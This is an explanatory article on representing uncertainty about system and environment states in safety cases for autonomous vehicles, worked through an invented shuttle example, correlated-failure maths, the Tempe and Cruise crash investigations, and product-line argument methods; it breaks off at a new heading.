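# Representing Uncertainty About System and Environment States in Safety Arguments

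## What is a safety argument, and where does uncertainty enter it?

A safety argument is the structured reasoning that links evidence about a system to the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security. Developers write the case, and independent assessors and certification authorities decide whether they believe it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Because the environment is part of the claim, anything the developers do not know about the environment makes the claim uncertain too.

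On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems and based it on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent human. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is goal-based, which means it sets out what a company must show and lets the company decide how. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as technology-neutral guidance for a structured set of claims, argument and evidence.

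### A small argument for a shuttle

The example here is a self-driving shuttle bus that follows a fixed route and detects pedestrians with a camera. It "misses" a pedestrian when it fails to detect someone in its way. The figures below are invented.

| Lighting | Share of encounters with pedestrians | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Night | 25% | 1 in 1,000 |
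| Low sun | 5% | 1 in 100 |
| Requirement, all encounters together | 100% | No more than 1 in 1,000 |

Each lighting row in the table is a state, meaning a condition that the system or its environment may be in. The shuttle also has states, such as "camera dirty", but the table omits them to keep the calculation short.

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of a University of York project in the early 1990s. The current reference for it is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim appears as a "goal", in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it, and a "solution", in a circle, points to an item of evidence. Further shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads show support,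 and arrows with hollow heads connect a goal or a strategy to its context. Set out as indented text, an argument for the shuttle might look like this:

```
G1  Goal: The shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians on its route
    C1  Context: "Acceptably safe" means that the shuttle misses no more
        than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and stops for the others
    A1  Assumption: Lighting is acceptable
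    S1  Strategy: Argue over detecting pedestrians and stopping for them
        G2  Goal: The shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians
            Sn1  Solution: Daylight detection test report
        G3  Goal: The shuttle stops in time for pedestrians it detects
            Sn2  Solution: Braking test report
```

The diagram is easiest to read from the bottom. The report at Sn1 gives a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum G2 allows. Sn2 supports G3 in the same way. The author then uses the strategy to assert that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. Under the Working Group's rules, a diagram like this means that the truth of the supporting goals is enough to establish the goal above them, and that the cited evidence is enough to establish the truth of the goal it supports. Core GSN has no symbol for "true most of the time". The Working Group also says that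 drawing an argument does not make it true, so the reader has to judge what the author asserts.

The weak point is the assumption A1. In GSN, an assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that the author takes as true. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it without being repeated, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. So G2 means that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians *when lighting is acceptable*, although that condition does not appear in its box. Large arguments span many diagrams, and a reviewer who starts reading this one at G2 could easily miss the condition.

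With A1 in place, the diagram is a single-state argument. It assumes one state and gives each claim one truth value in that state. The detection tests took place in daylight, so the evidence covers 70% of encounters and doesn't support any claim about the remaining 30%. The assumption is visible in the diagram, so anyone can challenge it. But "acceptable" has no threshold, and no goal commits the operator to keeping the shuttle in the depot when the light is bad. The assumption hides more risk when the states it leaves out are more dangerous, and the shuttle misses pedestrians a hundred times as often in low sun as in daylight.

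### Turning the assumption into a boundary

Developers of automated vehicles can write A1 in a more disciplined way by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they design the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in the EU, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in its definition of the domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a taxonomy for describing these domains, with static attributes such as road geometry and changing ones such as weather and illumination. The shuttle's engineers could use it to replace "acceptable lighting" with a minimum light level and a range of sun angles, which a reviewer can check.

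Once developers have defined the conditions in which a vehicle will operate, they need to give the reviewer more than evidence that it drives safely within them. Guidance from the University of York also asks them to show that the vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by putting itself in a minimum-risk condition. Hawkins and colleagues, also at York, make the same division at the top of their model argument. They support their overall claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, with one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it, including unplanned excursions.

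Narrowing the domain is often good engineering. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), class it as uncertainty prevention and put prevention first as a rule of thumb, because it removes the need for further measures. For the shuttle, though, some conditions are easier to exclude than others. Closing the service at night takes little more than a clock. Low sun is harder to exclude because it comes in the middle of the working day, depends on cloud and the direction of the street, and may have to be recognised with the same camera it is dazzling. The European Commission's regulation lists low sunlight glaring into cameras, along with heavy rain, as an example of a critical scenario. Whether or not the engineers exclude low sun, the argument has to deal with more than one state. If they keep it in the domain, the domain contains several states with very different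 miss rates. If they exclude it, the argument needs a new claim that the shuttle can detect whether it is inside the domain.

### Two things an engineer may not know

State uncertainty means not knowing which state the system or environment is in, or will be in. On the shuttle, for example, we may not know whether the sun will be low at the next crossing. Argument uncertainty, the opposite of confidence, is doubt about whether the argument and its evidence justify the claim. For example, the shuttle's detection test used adult volunteers, so we may doubt that its results apply to children.

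Burton and Herd proposed a closely related distinction in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme as a loop in which a system observes its environment and decides what to do. The environment is unpredictable and nobody knows it completely. The observations are noisy and cover a limited field of view. The system is complex, works from incomplete information and may run non-deterministic algorithms. All of this contributes to what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a claim holds.

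The two uncertainties are connected, but either can be large while the other is small. Suppose the operator has years of records on lighting along the route and a huge number of test encounters in every lighting state. Nobody can say whether the next pedestrian will step out in low sun, yet the argument about the overall miss rate may be very solid. In a tunnel with constant artificial light, the lighting state is known exactly, but the argument is still poor if the only evidence is one afternoon of tests with a few mannequins. More testing would strengthen that argument, but it would not help predict when the sun will come out on the outdoor route.

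Argument uncertainty can enter at several points. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists some of them while describing Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. One is the wording of the top claim, because a miss rate may be the wrong measure if most of the pedestrians the shuttle misses are wheelchair users. Another is the maturity of the theories behind the argument, such as the theory used to apply test-track results to a busy street. The evidence may also be missing or of doubtful origin, as when a test report describes an older version of the detection software.

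A second division, independent of the first, separates aleatory uncertainty, which is variation in the world itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about the world. Gansch and Adee explain the difference with a universe of two planets. An observer records the planets' positions many times and estimates the probability of finding a planet in any given region. Under that model, a planet's position at any instant is still a matter of chance, which is aleatory uncertainty. The observer's probabilities also differ somewhat from the true ones because the record is finite. This gap is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

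For the shuttle, uncertainty about whether the next encounter falls in low sun is aleatory. In the table, 5 in 100 encounters do, but even knowing that rate exactly would not tell the engineers which ones. Uncertainty about whether 5% is the right figure is epistemic. If the engineers counted encounters only in June, the figure may well be wrong for December, and counting through the winter would correct it.

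Gansch and Adee add another kind, ontological uncertainty, which covers things missing from the model altogether. In their example, an unmodeled third planet bends the orbits. For the shuttle, the equivalent would be a lighting condition that nobody thought to put in the table, such as headlights reflected off a wet road. They argue that a safety case for a system in an open environment should show that its authors have addressed this possibility, since they can never rule it out.

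How much counts as chance depends partly on the model. Gansch and Adee point out that Newton's laws describe the same two planets without probabilities. Likewise, the shuttle's engineers could use an almanac and a street map to work out exactly when the sun will be low over each crossing, leaving only the cloud and the pedestrians as random. So state uncertainty should not all be classed as aleatory, nor argument uncertainty all as epistemic. For example, uncertainty about whether the camera is dirty right now is epistemic, because this is a fact about the shuttle's current state that is unavailable to the software.

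### The forecast and the forecaster

Probabilities can enter a safety argument in two places, and the numbers look alike in both. An internal probability is part of a claim, as in "the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians". An external probability expresses an assessor's confidence in a claim, as in "I am 90% sure that this claim is true". The terms come from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives some nuclear systems as an example of arguments with internal probabilities. In such arguments, probabilities appear in the top claim, the evidence and the claims between them, and specific theories relate the probabilities at one step to those at the next. External probabilities typically apply to unconditional claims, such as "the system is correct".

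Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the analogy of a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. Such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, so the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind it, and is separate from any probability in the forecast itself, such as "a 70% chance of rain".

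The analogy makes safety cases look slightly better supported than they are. A forecaster issues a forecast every day and soon has a track record, though Barrett and colleagues add that the record must be a fair guide to future forecasts. The shuttle's developers may have written only one safety case, so their assessor's 90% is mostly judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby openly treat such figures as subjective, preferably a consensus among assessors, but allow them to be combined with statistical evidence such as failure-free operation.

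Trouble starts when someone folds the two numbers into one. Imagine two shuttles:

- The assessors know for certain that shuttle A detects 90% of pedestrians.
- For shuttle B the claim is that it detects 99.9%, and the assessors are 90% confident that the claim is true.

Multiplying detection rate by confidence gives both shuttles a score of about 0.90. The score therefore doesn't distinguish shuttle A, which is dangerous and needs a redesign, from shuttle B, which may be excellent and needs more evidence.

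B's 0.90 is not the chance that it will detect the next pedestrian either, because that chance also depends on how B performs if the claim is false, which the 0.90 doesn't measure. If B would then detect nobody, the chance is 0.9 × 0.999, or roughly 90%. If B would miss 2 in 1,000 pedestrians instead of 1, the chance is about 99.9%. The product is therefore a lower bound, and treating it as an estimate assumes that B detects nobody if the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief in a system's safety as some function of the two probabilities, which they prudently leave unspecified.

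Keeping the numbers apart also makes it easier to see the trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer can make a very strong claim, such as "poses no risk", and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker probabilistic claim and support it better. The shuttle's requirement of 1 in 1,000 is a claim of the weaker kind. For such requirements, Barrett and colleagues repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put the probability inside the argument and justify it there explicitly.

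Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest, in passing, that one case could handle aleatory uncertainty internally and epistemic uncertainty externally. The 5% share of low sun would then be part of the claim, and the worry that somebody counted only in June would lower the assessor's confidence in it. This is a sensible default, but it fits the dirty camera badly, because the shuttle's own software has to deal with that epistemic uncertainty minute by minute in operation, after the assessment is finished.

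### What a method can attach to a claim

Single-state arguments attach one truth value to each claim. The alternatives attach something richer, and they differ mainly in what that is:

- A truth value per state. G2 is true in daylight, true at night (just) and false in low sun.
- A probability. There is a 95% chance that an encounter falls in a state where G2 holds. Some methods revise such figures as the shuttle gathers experience.
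- A range, for when nobody can defend a single figure: "between 90% and 97%".
- A belief triple. Subjective logic splits an opinion on a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, and keeps a base rate alongside. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) the uncertainty is the "uncommitted belief mass", and it shrinks as evidence comes in.
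- A list of doubts. Each one, known as a defeater, is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. Defeaters need no numbers, and in the scheme of *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it as it was.

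## What goes wrong when an argument assumes one state?

The shuttle's engineers could drop the assumption about lighting, measure the miss rate in every lighting state, and still end up with a single number that misleads people. Suppose they average the three rates, weighting each by its share of encounters:

```
0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00082
```

That is 82 misses in 100,000 encounters, which is under the limit of 100, so the shuttle meets its requirement. But the misses are spread very unevenly across the states.

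| Lighting | Encounters | Misses | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70,000 | 7 | 9% |
| Night | 25,000 | 25 | 30% |
| Low sun | 5,000 | 50 | 61% |
| Total | 100,000 | 82 | 100% |

Low sun accounts for 5% of encounters and 61% of misses. If someone always crosses the route in low sun, the shuttle will miss them 1 time in 100, ten times the limit, however well it performs at noon. The requirement permits this because it limits only the average miss rate over all encounters. Perhaps it shouldn't, but a reviewer who sees only the overall rate of 0.00082 has no reason to question it.

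The result also depends heavily on the 5% figure for low sun. If the share is really 7%, and the daylight share falls by the same amount, the miss rate is 1.02 in 1,000 and the shuttle fails its safety target. Engineers who can't determine the share precisely can use a range in the calculation instead of a single figure.

More testing doesn't help if all the tests take place in one state. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, derive how many failure-free trials are needed to show that failures are rare. At 95% confidence, the number is about three divided by the tolerable failure rate, or 3,000 encounters for a limit of 1 in 1,000. In daylight, the shuttle has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. With all three lighting states in their real proportions, the chance is about 9%, because the shuttle only narrowly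 meets the requirement. Even a statistically sound daylight test would leave out encounters in the other two lighting states.

### Two detectors under the same sun

An obvious remedy is a second detector. Suppose it has the same miss rates as the first, and that within any one lighting state the two miss pedestrians independently of each other. The shuttle now fails to detect someone only if both detectors miss. An engineer who knows only the average might square it and get 0.67 in a million. The correct method is to square the miss rate within each state and then take the average:

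```
0.70 × 0.0001² + 0.25 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0000053
```

This is 5.3 in a million, about eight times the engineer's figure, and 95% of it comes from low sun. The detectors don't affect each other, but they work in the same light. When one misses a pedestrian, the sun is probably low, and the other also performs poorly in low sun. When the first detector misses, the second also misses about 1 time in 156, compared with the 1 in 1,220 that the average suggests.

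The general result comes from the theory of software diversity. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, studied programs that different people write independently to the same specification, so that a majority vote can overrule a faulty version. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For two versions picked at random, the probability that both fail is

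```
average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

where the averages run over the inputs that occur in use. Squaring the average leaves out the variance. The variance is zero only if θ is the same for essentially every input, so versions fail independently overall only if no input is harder than any other. In the shuttle's case, θ is the miss rate in a lighting state. Its variance is 4.6 in a million, which is the whole gap between 0.67 and 5.3.

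Engineers have a strong incentive to assume independence because it saves a lot of testing. Suppose the limit for double misses were one in a million. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million encounters without a double miss. If the detectors were independent, engineers could test each one against a limit of 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,700 encounters per detector by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. Both of the shuttle's detectors do miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, but the pair's rate of double misses is five times the limit.

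Assuming independence even within each lighting state is optimistic, since the same glare may dazzle two cameras at once. Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks on small public image collections, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even in the most diverse networks, errors had a correlation close to 0.60. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still not independent. These are toy tasks, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a shuttle. But when failures are rare, even very small correlations matter. The eightfold error above corresponds to a correlation of just 0.006.

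Practical experience also suggests caution about large calculated gains. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, puts the average gain from diverse systems at one or two orders of magnitude (roughly 10- to 100-fold). The shuttle's gain is above that range whether it is calculated state by state (156-fold) or by squaring the average (1,220-fold).

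Differences between states can also help engineers. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, and showed that such versions can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. To get this benefit, the shuttle would need a second detector that does badly in different conditions from the first. A thermal camera, for example, might miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in daylight and 1 in 10,000 at night and in low sun. Its average miss rate would be 0.73 in 1,000, only slightly better than the ordinary camera's 0.82. But a thermal camera and an ordinary one would both miss the same pedestrian about 0.15 times in a million, compared with 5.3 for two ordinary cameras. An engineer who knew only the averages would expect little difference between the two pairs.

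### When the assumption stops being true

These calculations use a miss rate for every state, but the shuttle's original argument has only the assumption A1, "lighting is acceptable". When the lighting is bad, the claim about detection no longer supports any conclusion about safety. If "acceptable" means daylight, A1 is false in 30% of encounters, and those encounters contain 91% of the misses. No claim in the diagram covers how anyone would notice the bad lighting, what the shuttle would do next, or whether that would be safe.

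Adding a fallback, such as pulling over when the light gets bad, would not solve the problem. The shuttle's estimate of the lighting could be wrong, and the fallback would make its own assumptions, such as that there is a clear space to pull into. Wrong estimates and fallbacks whose assumptions were false played a large part in two accidents that investigators have documented in detail.

### Tempe, March 2018

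On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

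| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
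| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and without them it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software combined her new history with a typical goal for that class. For a vehicle or bicycle, that goal is to continue along its lane, so neither prediction had her walking in front of the car.

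The software had committed to one class at a time and discarded evidence that the object was moving across the road, which was true whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or unknown. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

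Another change dealt with a missing state. The original software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and they routinely encountered them. The software could still predict a mid-block crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it kept detecting that person and classifying them as a pedestrian. Considering several candidate classes would therefore have produced this prediction only if "pedestrian" had been one of them.

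The design also assumed that the operator would be watching the road. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over, but it didn't alert her when that second began. She had been looking down towards where she kept her phone, and did so for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had reason to doubt the assumption because it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

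The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence about the design of the car and its supervision, but it is not a test of written safety arguments that assume one state. The NTSB found that Uber's group had no formal safety plan, and nobody can tell whether writing an argument with several states would have changed the design.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published the findings along with a law firm's report on how the company dealt with regulators.

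Exponent traced the second movement to a wrong conclusion about the kind of impact. The software located collisions using the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The lidar, a laser sensor, had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the software recorded a side impact although the front of the car had hit her. It therefore chose to pull over in the outermost lane rather than make the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map had a mislabelled lane edge, so the software rejected the spot. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and reached 7.7 mph.

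Over the next few seconds, a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and her body resisted the car's motion enough to trigger the traction control. The software did not revise its conclusion in response to this further evidence. The car finally stopped because inconsistent wheel-speed readings put it into a degraded mode, not because it had detected a person underneath.

Unlike in Tempe, the object's unstable classification did not contribute to what the car did after the collision. Exponent explained that the collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. When an object's classification is uncertain, it is sensible to choose the response that protects the most vulnerable possible object. The software did not treat the location of the impact as cautiously.

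Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car's recent data already indicated that a pedestrian had probably been in a collision and then dropped out of tracking, and that the car should have needed at least a remote operator's override before moving again. Koopman adds in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that waiting could have avoided the dragging entirely. Comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are supports this view. Waiting needlessly blocks a lane for a while. If dragging someone is, say, 10,000 times worse than that, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. Even if a side impact had been by far the most likely explanation, that would not have justified moving.

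The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a fallback that safety guidance recommends for a vehicle that can't continue normally. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. Pulling over may well be safer than stopping in traffic after a minor side impact, but it was far more dangerous with a person under the car.

Neither Exponent nor the law firm reviewed Cruise's overall safety processes, so Cruise's filing provides no evidence on whether its written safety argument assumed a single state. A list of states would have helped only if it had included "person under the car" and someone had then checked what the fallback would do in that state. The filing describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Two accidents can show how a wrong estimate leads to harm, but they can't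 establish how often that happens.

### Where one state is enough

Engineers have good reasons to keep writing single-state arguments. The shuttle's fits on about ten lines, and a reviewer can check in a few minutes whether each claim follows. Extra states multiply the work. Three kinds of lighting, a clean or dirty camera, a dry or wet road, and an attentive or distracted supervisor already make 24 combinations. Showing a miss rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 in each combination, at 95% confidence, would take about 72,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 3,000 for a single state. Some combinations are also so rare that the engineers would struggle to find enough encounters to test.

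Engineers can sometimes avoid this work by arguing from the worst state. If they show that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in low sun, the limit also holds in better light, and nobody needs to know how often the sun is low. But the shuttle in the example misses 1 in 100 in low sun, so it would fail this test even though it meets its requirement. It may also be hard to tell which state is worst, since the ordinary camera performs poorly in low sun while the imaginary thermal camera is weakest in daylight.

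Assuming a single state is also harmless when the failure rate hardly varies between states. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is then close to zero, and squaring the average gives nearly the right answer. If a shuttle ran only in a tunnel with constant artificial light, its safety argument could reasonably assume one lighting state, especially if a light meter stopped the service when the lamps failed. Gansch and Adee count narrow operating conditions as uncertainty prevention, along with simple architectures and components with well-known behaviour. But the shuttle's outdoor route is an open environment, and they add that in such environments it will not be enough to prevent uncertainty and remove it through analysis and field observation, so the system also has to tolerate some.

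## How can one argument cover several named states without probabilities?

The shuttle's engineers can replace the assumption "lighting is acceptable" with a separate claim for each kind of lighting. Let S be the set of lighting conditions that the shuttle may meet, and let P(x) stand for "in lighting x, the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians". They then want to show:

```
for all x in S, P(x)
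```

To support this claim, they choose subsets X1, X2, ..., Xn of lighting conditions and write one subgoal for each: "for all x in X1, P(x)", and so on. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, call this step domain decomposition and give the condition that makes it sound:

```
S ⊆ X1 ∪ X2 ∪ ... ∪ Xn
```

This means every condition in S must belong to at least one of the subsets. Any condition x in S then lies in some subset Xk, and the subgoal for Xk gives P(x), so the claim holds throughout S. The subsets may overlap or include conditions outside S, which makes more work for the engineers but leaves the argument sound.

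The new claim is stricter than the shuttle's requirement for the average. The shuttle meets that requirement even though P is false in low sun. Calculating the average requires a weight for each subset, so truth values alone are not enough.

### The state nobody listed

Suppose the engineers define daylight as more than 1,000 lux, night as less than 10 lux, and low sun by the angle between the sun and the camera. On a cloudy evening the light falls through 100 lux, which is in none of the three subsets. If the shuttle failed to detect 1 in 50 pedestrians at dusk, the claim above the three subgoals would be false even if all three were true. None of the test reports would show the problem, because each covers only its own subset.

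One precaution is to state coverage as a separate goal with its own evidence, such as a check that the ranges leave no gaps. A reviewer can then challenge that claim directly. Coverage is easy to get wrong, even in a formal paper. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) states the condition backwards, requiring the subsets to lie inside S instead of covering it. An argument with only a daylight subgoal would meet that condition. Their 2025 article states the condition correctly.

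The engineers could also guarantee coverage by adding a subset called "any other lighting". But its subgoal needs evidence too, and they can't test the shuttle in conditions they haven't thought of. They would have to support the subgoal with a behaviour instead, such as the shuttle stopping whenever the light matches none of the tested ranges.

The proof also covers only S, so it gives no protection against a condition that nobody included, such as headlights reflected off a wet road. An analyst can't find such an omission through logic but might find it through field observation.

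### Borrowing from product lines

In a longer argument, lighting matters to only some claims, so writing out the whole argument for each state produces nearly identical copies. Software companies have a similar problem when they sell many versions of one product. A software product line is a family of products that share most of their parts. The optional parts are called features, and a configuration is the set of features in a particular product. With n features there can be up to 2^n configurations, so 20 features can give more than a million products.

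Engineers keep one model for all configurations instead of a separate model for each. They label its elements with presence conditions, which are logical formulas that determine which configurations include each element. A separate formula, the feature model, rules out invalid combinations of features. To derive a product, the engineers pick a configuration and delete every element whose presence condition is false for that configuration.

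Murphy and colleagues apply the same idea to GSN-style arguments. Each goal has a presence condition, so it may appear in the argument for one product but not another. Its meaning can also vary, because "the product meets its requirements" is about a different product in each configuration. In *PLACIDUS*, such a goal is a function from configurations to truth values.

For the shuttle, let the features be "night" and "low sun". They give four combinations, and a feature model that forbids having both leaves three. The argument might then look like this, with presence conditions in square brackets:

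```
G1  [always]  The shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians
              in this lighting
    S1  Strategy: Argue over detecting pedestrians and stopping for them
        G2  [always]  The shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000
                      pedestrians in this lighting
            S2  Strategy: Use the test result for this lighting
                G4  [not night and not low sun]  It misses 1 in 10,000
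                    Sn1  Solution: Daylight detection test report
                G5  [night]  It misses 1 in 1,000
                    Sn3  Solution: Night detection test report
                G6  [low sun]  It misses 1 in 100
                    Sn4  Solution: Low-sun detection test report
        G3  [always]  The shuttle stops in time for pedestrians it detects
            Sn2  Solution: Braking test report
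```

Deleting G4 and G6 gives the argument for night, which is an ordinary single-state argument and holds, though with no margin. Deleting G4 and G5 gives the argument for low sun. All the remaining evidence is good, but G6 doesn't imply G2, so G1 has no support in low sun. G1 may still be true there, but this argument doesn't establish it.

Murphy and colleagues count the argument as supported only if the evidence is adequate and every step is sound in each configuration where it appears. They also reject a step that leaves a goal with nothing beneath it. If the engineers had forgotten G6, the low-sun argument would have nothing beneath G2, and the gap would be obvious.

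The gap at dusk is harder to notice. These labels treat anything that is neither night nor low sun as daylight, so G4 applies at dusk. The formulas therefore cover every case, but the tests at Sn1 took place in full daylight and don't provide evidence for dusk. A separate "daylight" feature with a minimum light level would show that dusk is not covered.

The engineers could repair the low-sun branch by changing what the shuttle does, for example by replacing G6 with "[low sun] The shuttle stands at a stop". A stationary shuttle has nobody in its way, so G2 would hold in low sun too. The new goal would need evidence that the shuttle stays at the stop whenever the sun is low.

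### One analysis for every configuration

Labels make the argument shorter, but they save little if the engineers still have to derive and check every configuration separately. The alternative is to "lift" a method of analysis, which means redefining it so that it works on the whole family at once. If f analyses a single product, its lifted version f↑ must satisfy

```
f↑(x)|c = f(x|c)    for every valid configuration c
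```

where x is the product line and "|c" means "derive the result for configuration c". On the left, the engineers analyse the family once and then read off the result for c. On the right, they derive the product first and analyse it alone. The two routes must lead to the same answer. Suppose f checks whether G2 has support. Its lifted version would return "yes, except in low sun", and reading off the result for night would give the same "yes" as checking the night argument by itself.

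Murphy and colleagues prove that lifting also works for patterns of argument such as domain decomposition. The argument step is sound in every relevant configuration if the pattern is valid for a single product, the lifted version is correct, and the pattern's condition, which for domain decomposition is coverage, holds in all of those configurations. When an argument relies on a lifted analysis tool, they add a subgoal that the tool was lifted correctly.

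Some tools do not meet the full condition. When any product in the family fails, they may report only one counterexample instead of every failing configuration. Murphy and colleagues call these tools quasi-lifts. A "pass" from such a tool still means that every product passes. But if the shuttle's argument failed, the tool might report only that it fails in low sun, without showing whether it also fails at night.

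The 2024 paper contains definitions and proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each logical step by computer. One theorem states that the labelled argument is deductively correct exactly when every argument derived from it is. The proofs give strong assurance about the method, but less about any particular argument built with it. The group's modelling tool is separate from the Lean proofs and doesn't check templates as users apply them, so people must verify the templates beforehand. A proof also can't establish that a test report is relevant to the street where the shuttle runs.

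The group tried the method on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, by making some functions of an existing pump model optional. The 2024 version has six optional features and 36 valid configurations, and the 2025 version has five features and 20 configurations. In the later version, the top claim is that a pump never gives a dose immediately after an alarm. A lifted search of the model found every alarm state and the configurations that contain it. The tool then turned each state into a subgoal with the matching presence condition, so nobody had to work out by hand which pumps have which alarms. One alarm, for unsafe dose rates, exists only in pumps that monitor the rate. A lifted model checker, which exhaustively explores a model's possible behaviour, found no violation in any of those pumps.

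They then added programmable infusions and extended the visual display, which by their count raised the number of configurations to 25. The tool labelled each part of the argument "reuse", "recheck" or "revise" separately for each set of configurations. Existing pumps without a display needed no new evidence. Those with a display needed a new run of the model checker, and the programmable pumps had a new alarm that the argument didn't yet cover. Similar labels would be useful for the shuttle. If the operator fitted new headlamps, the engineers would have to repeat the night tests but could reuse the daylight results.

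The pump argument is a narrow, incomplete example that the method's developers made to demonstrate it. They call for further evaluation, ideally with industrial engineers. The study shows that the method can work on a small example, but doesn't measure how much time the method saves or whether reviewers make fewer mistakes.

If detection depends only on the lighting and the camera, the engineers need six detection results instead of one for each of the 24 combinations of lighting, camera, road and supervisor counted earlier. That would cut the test from 72,000 encounters without a miss to 18,000. But this reduction depends on the claim that a wet road doesn't affect detection, and reflected headlights are a good reason to doubt it. In a software model, an analysis can often prove that a feature has no effect on a property. For a camera on a street, the engineers would need tests to show that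 the wet road has no effect, and those tests would offset some of the reduction.

### When the answer is "maybe"

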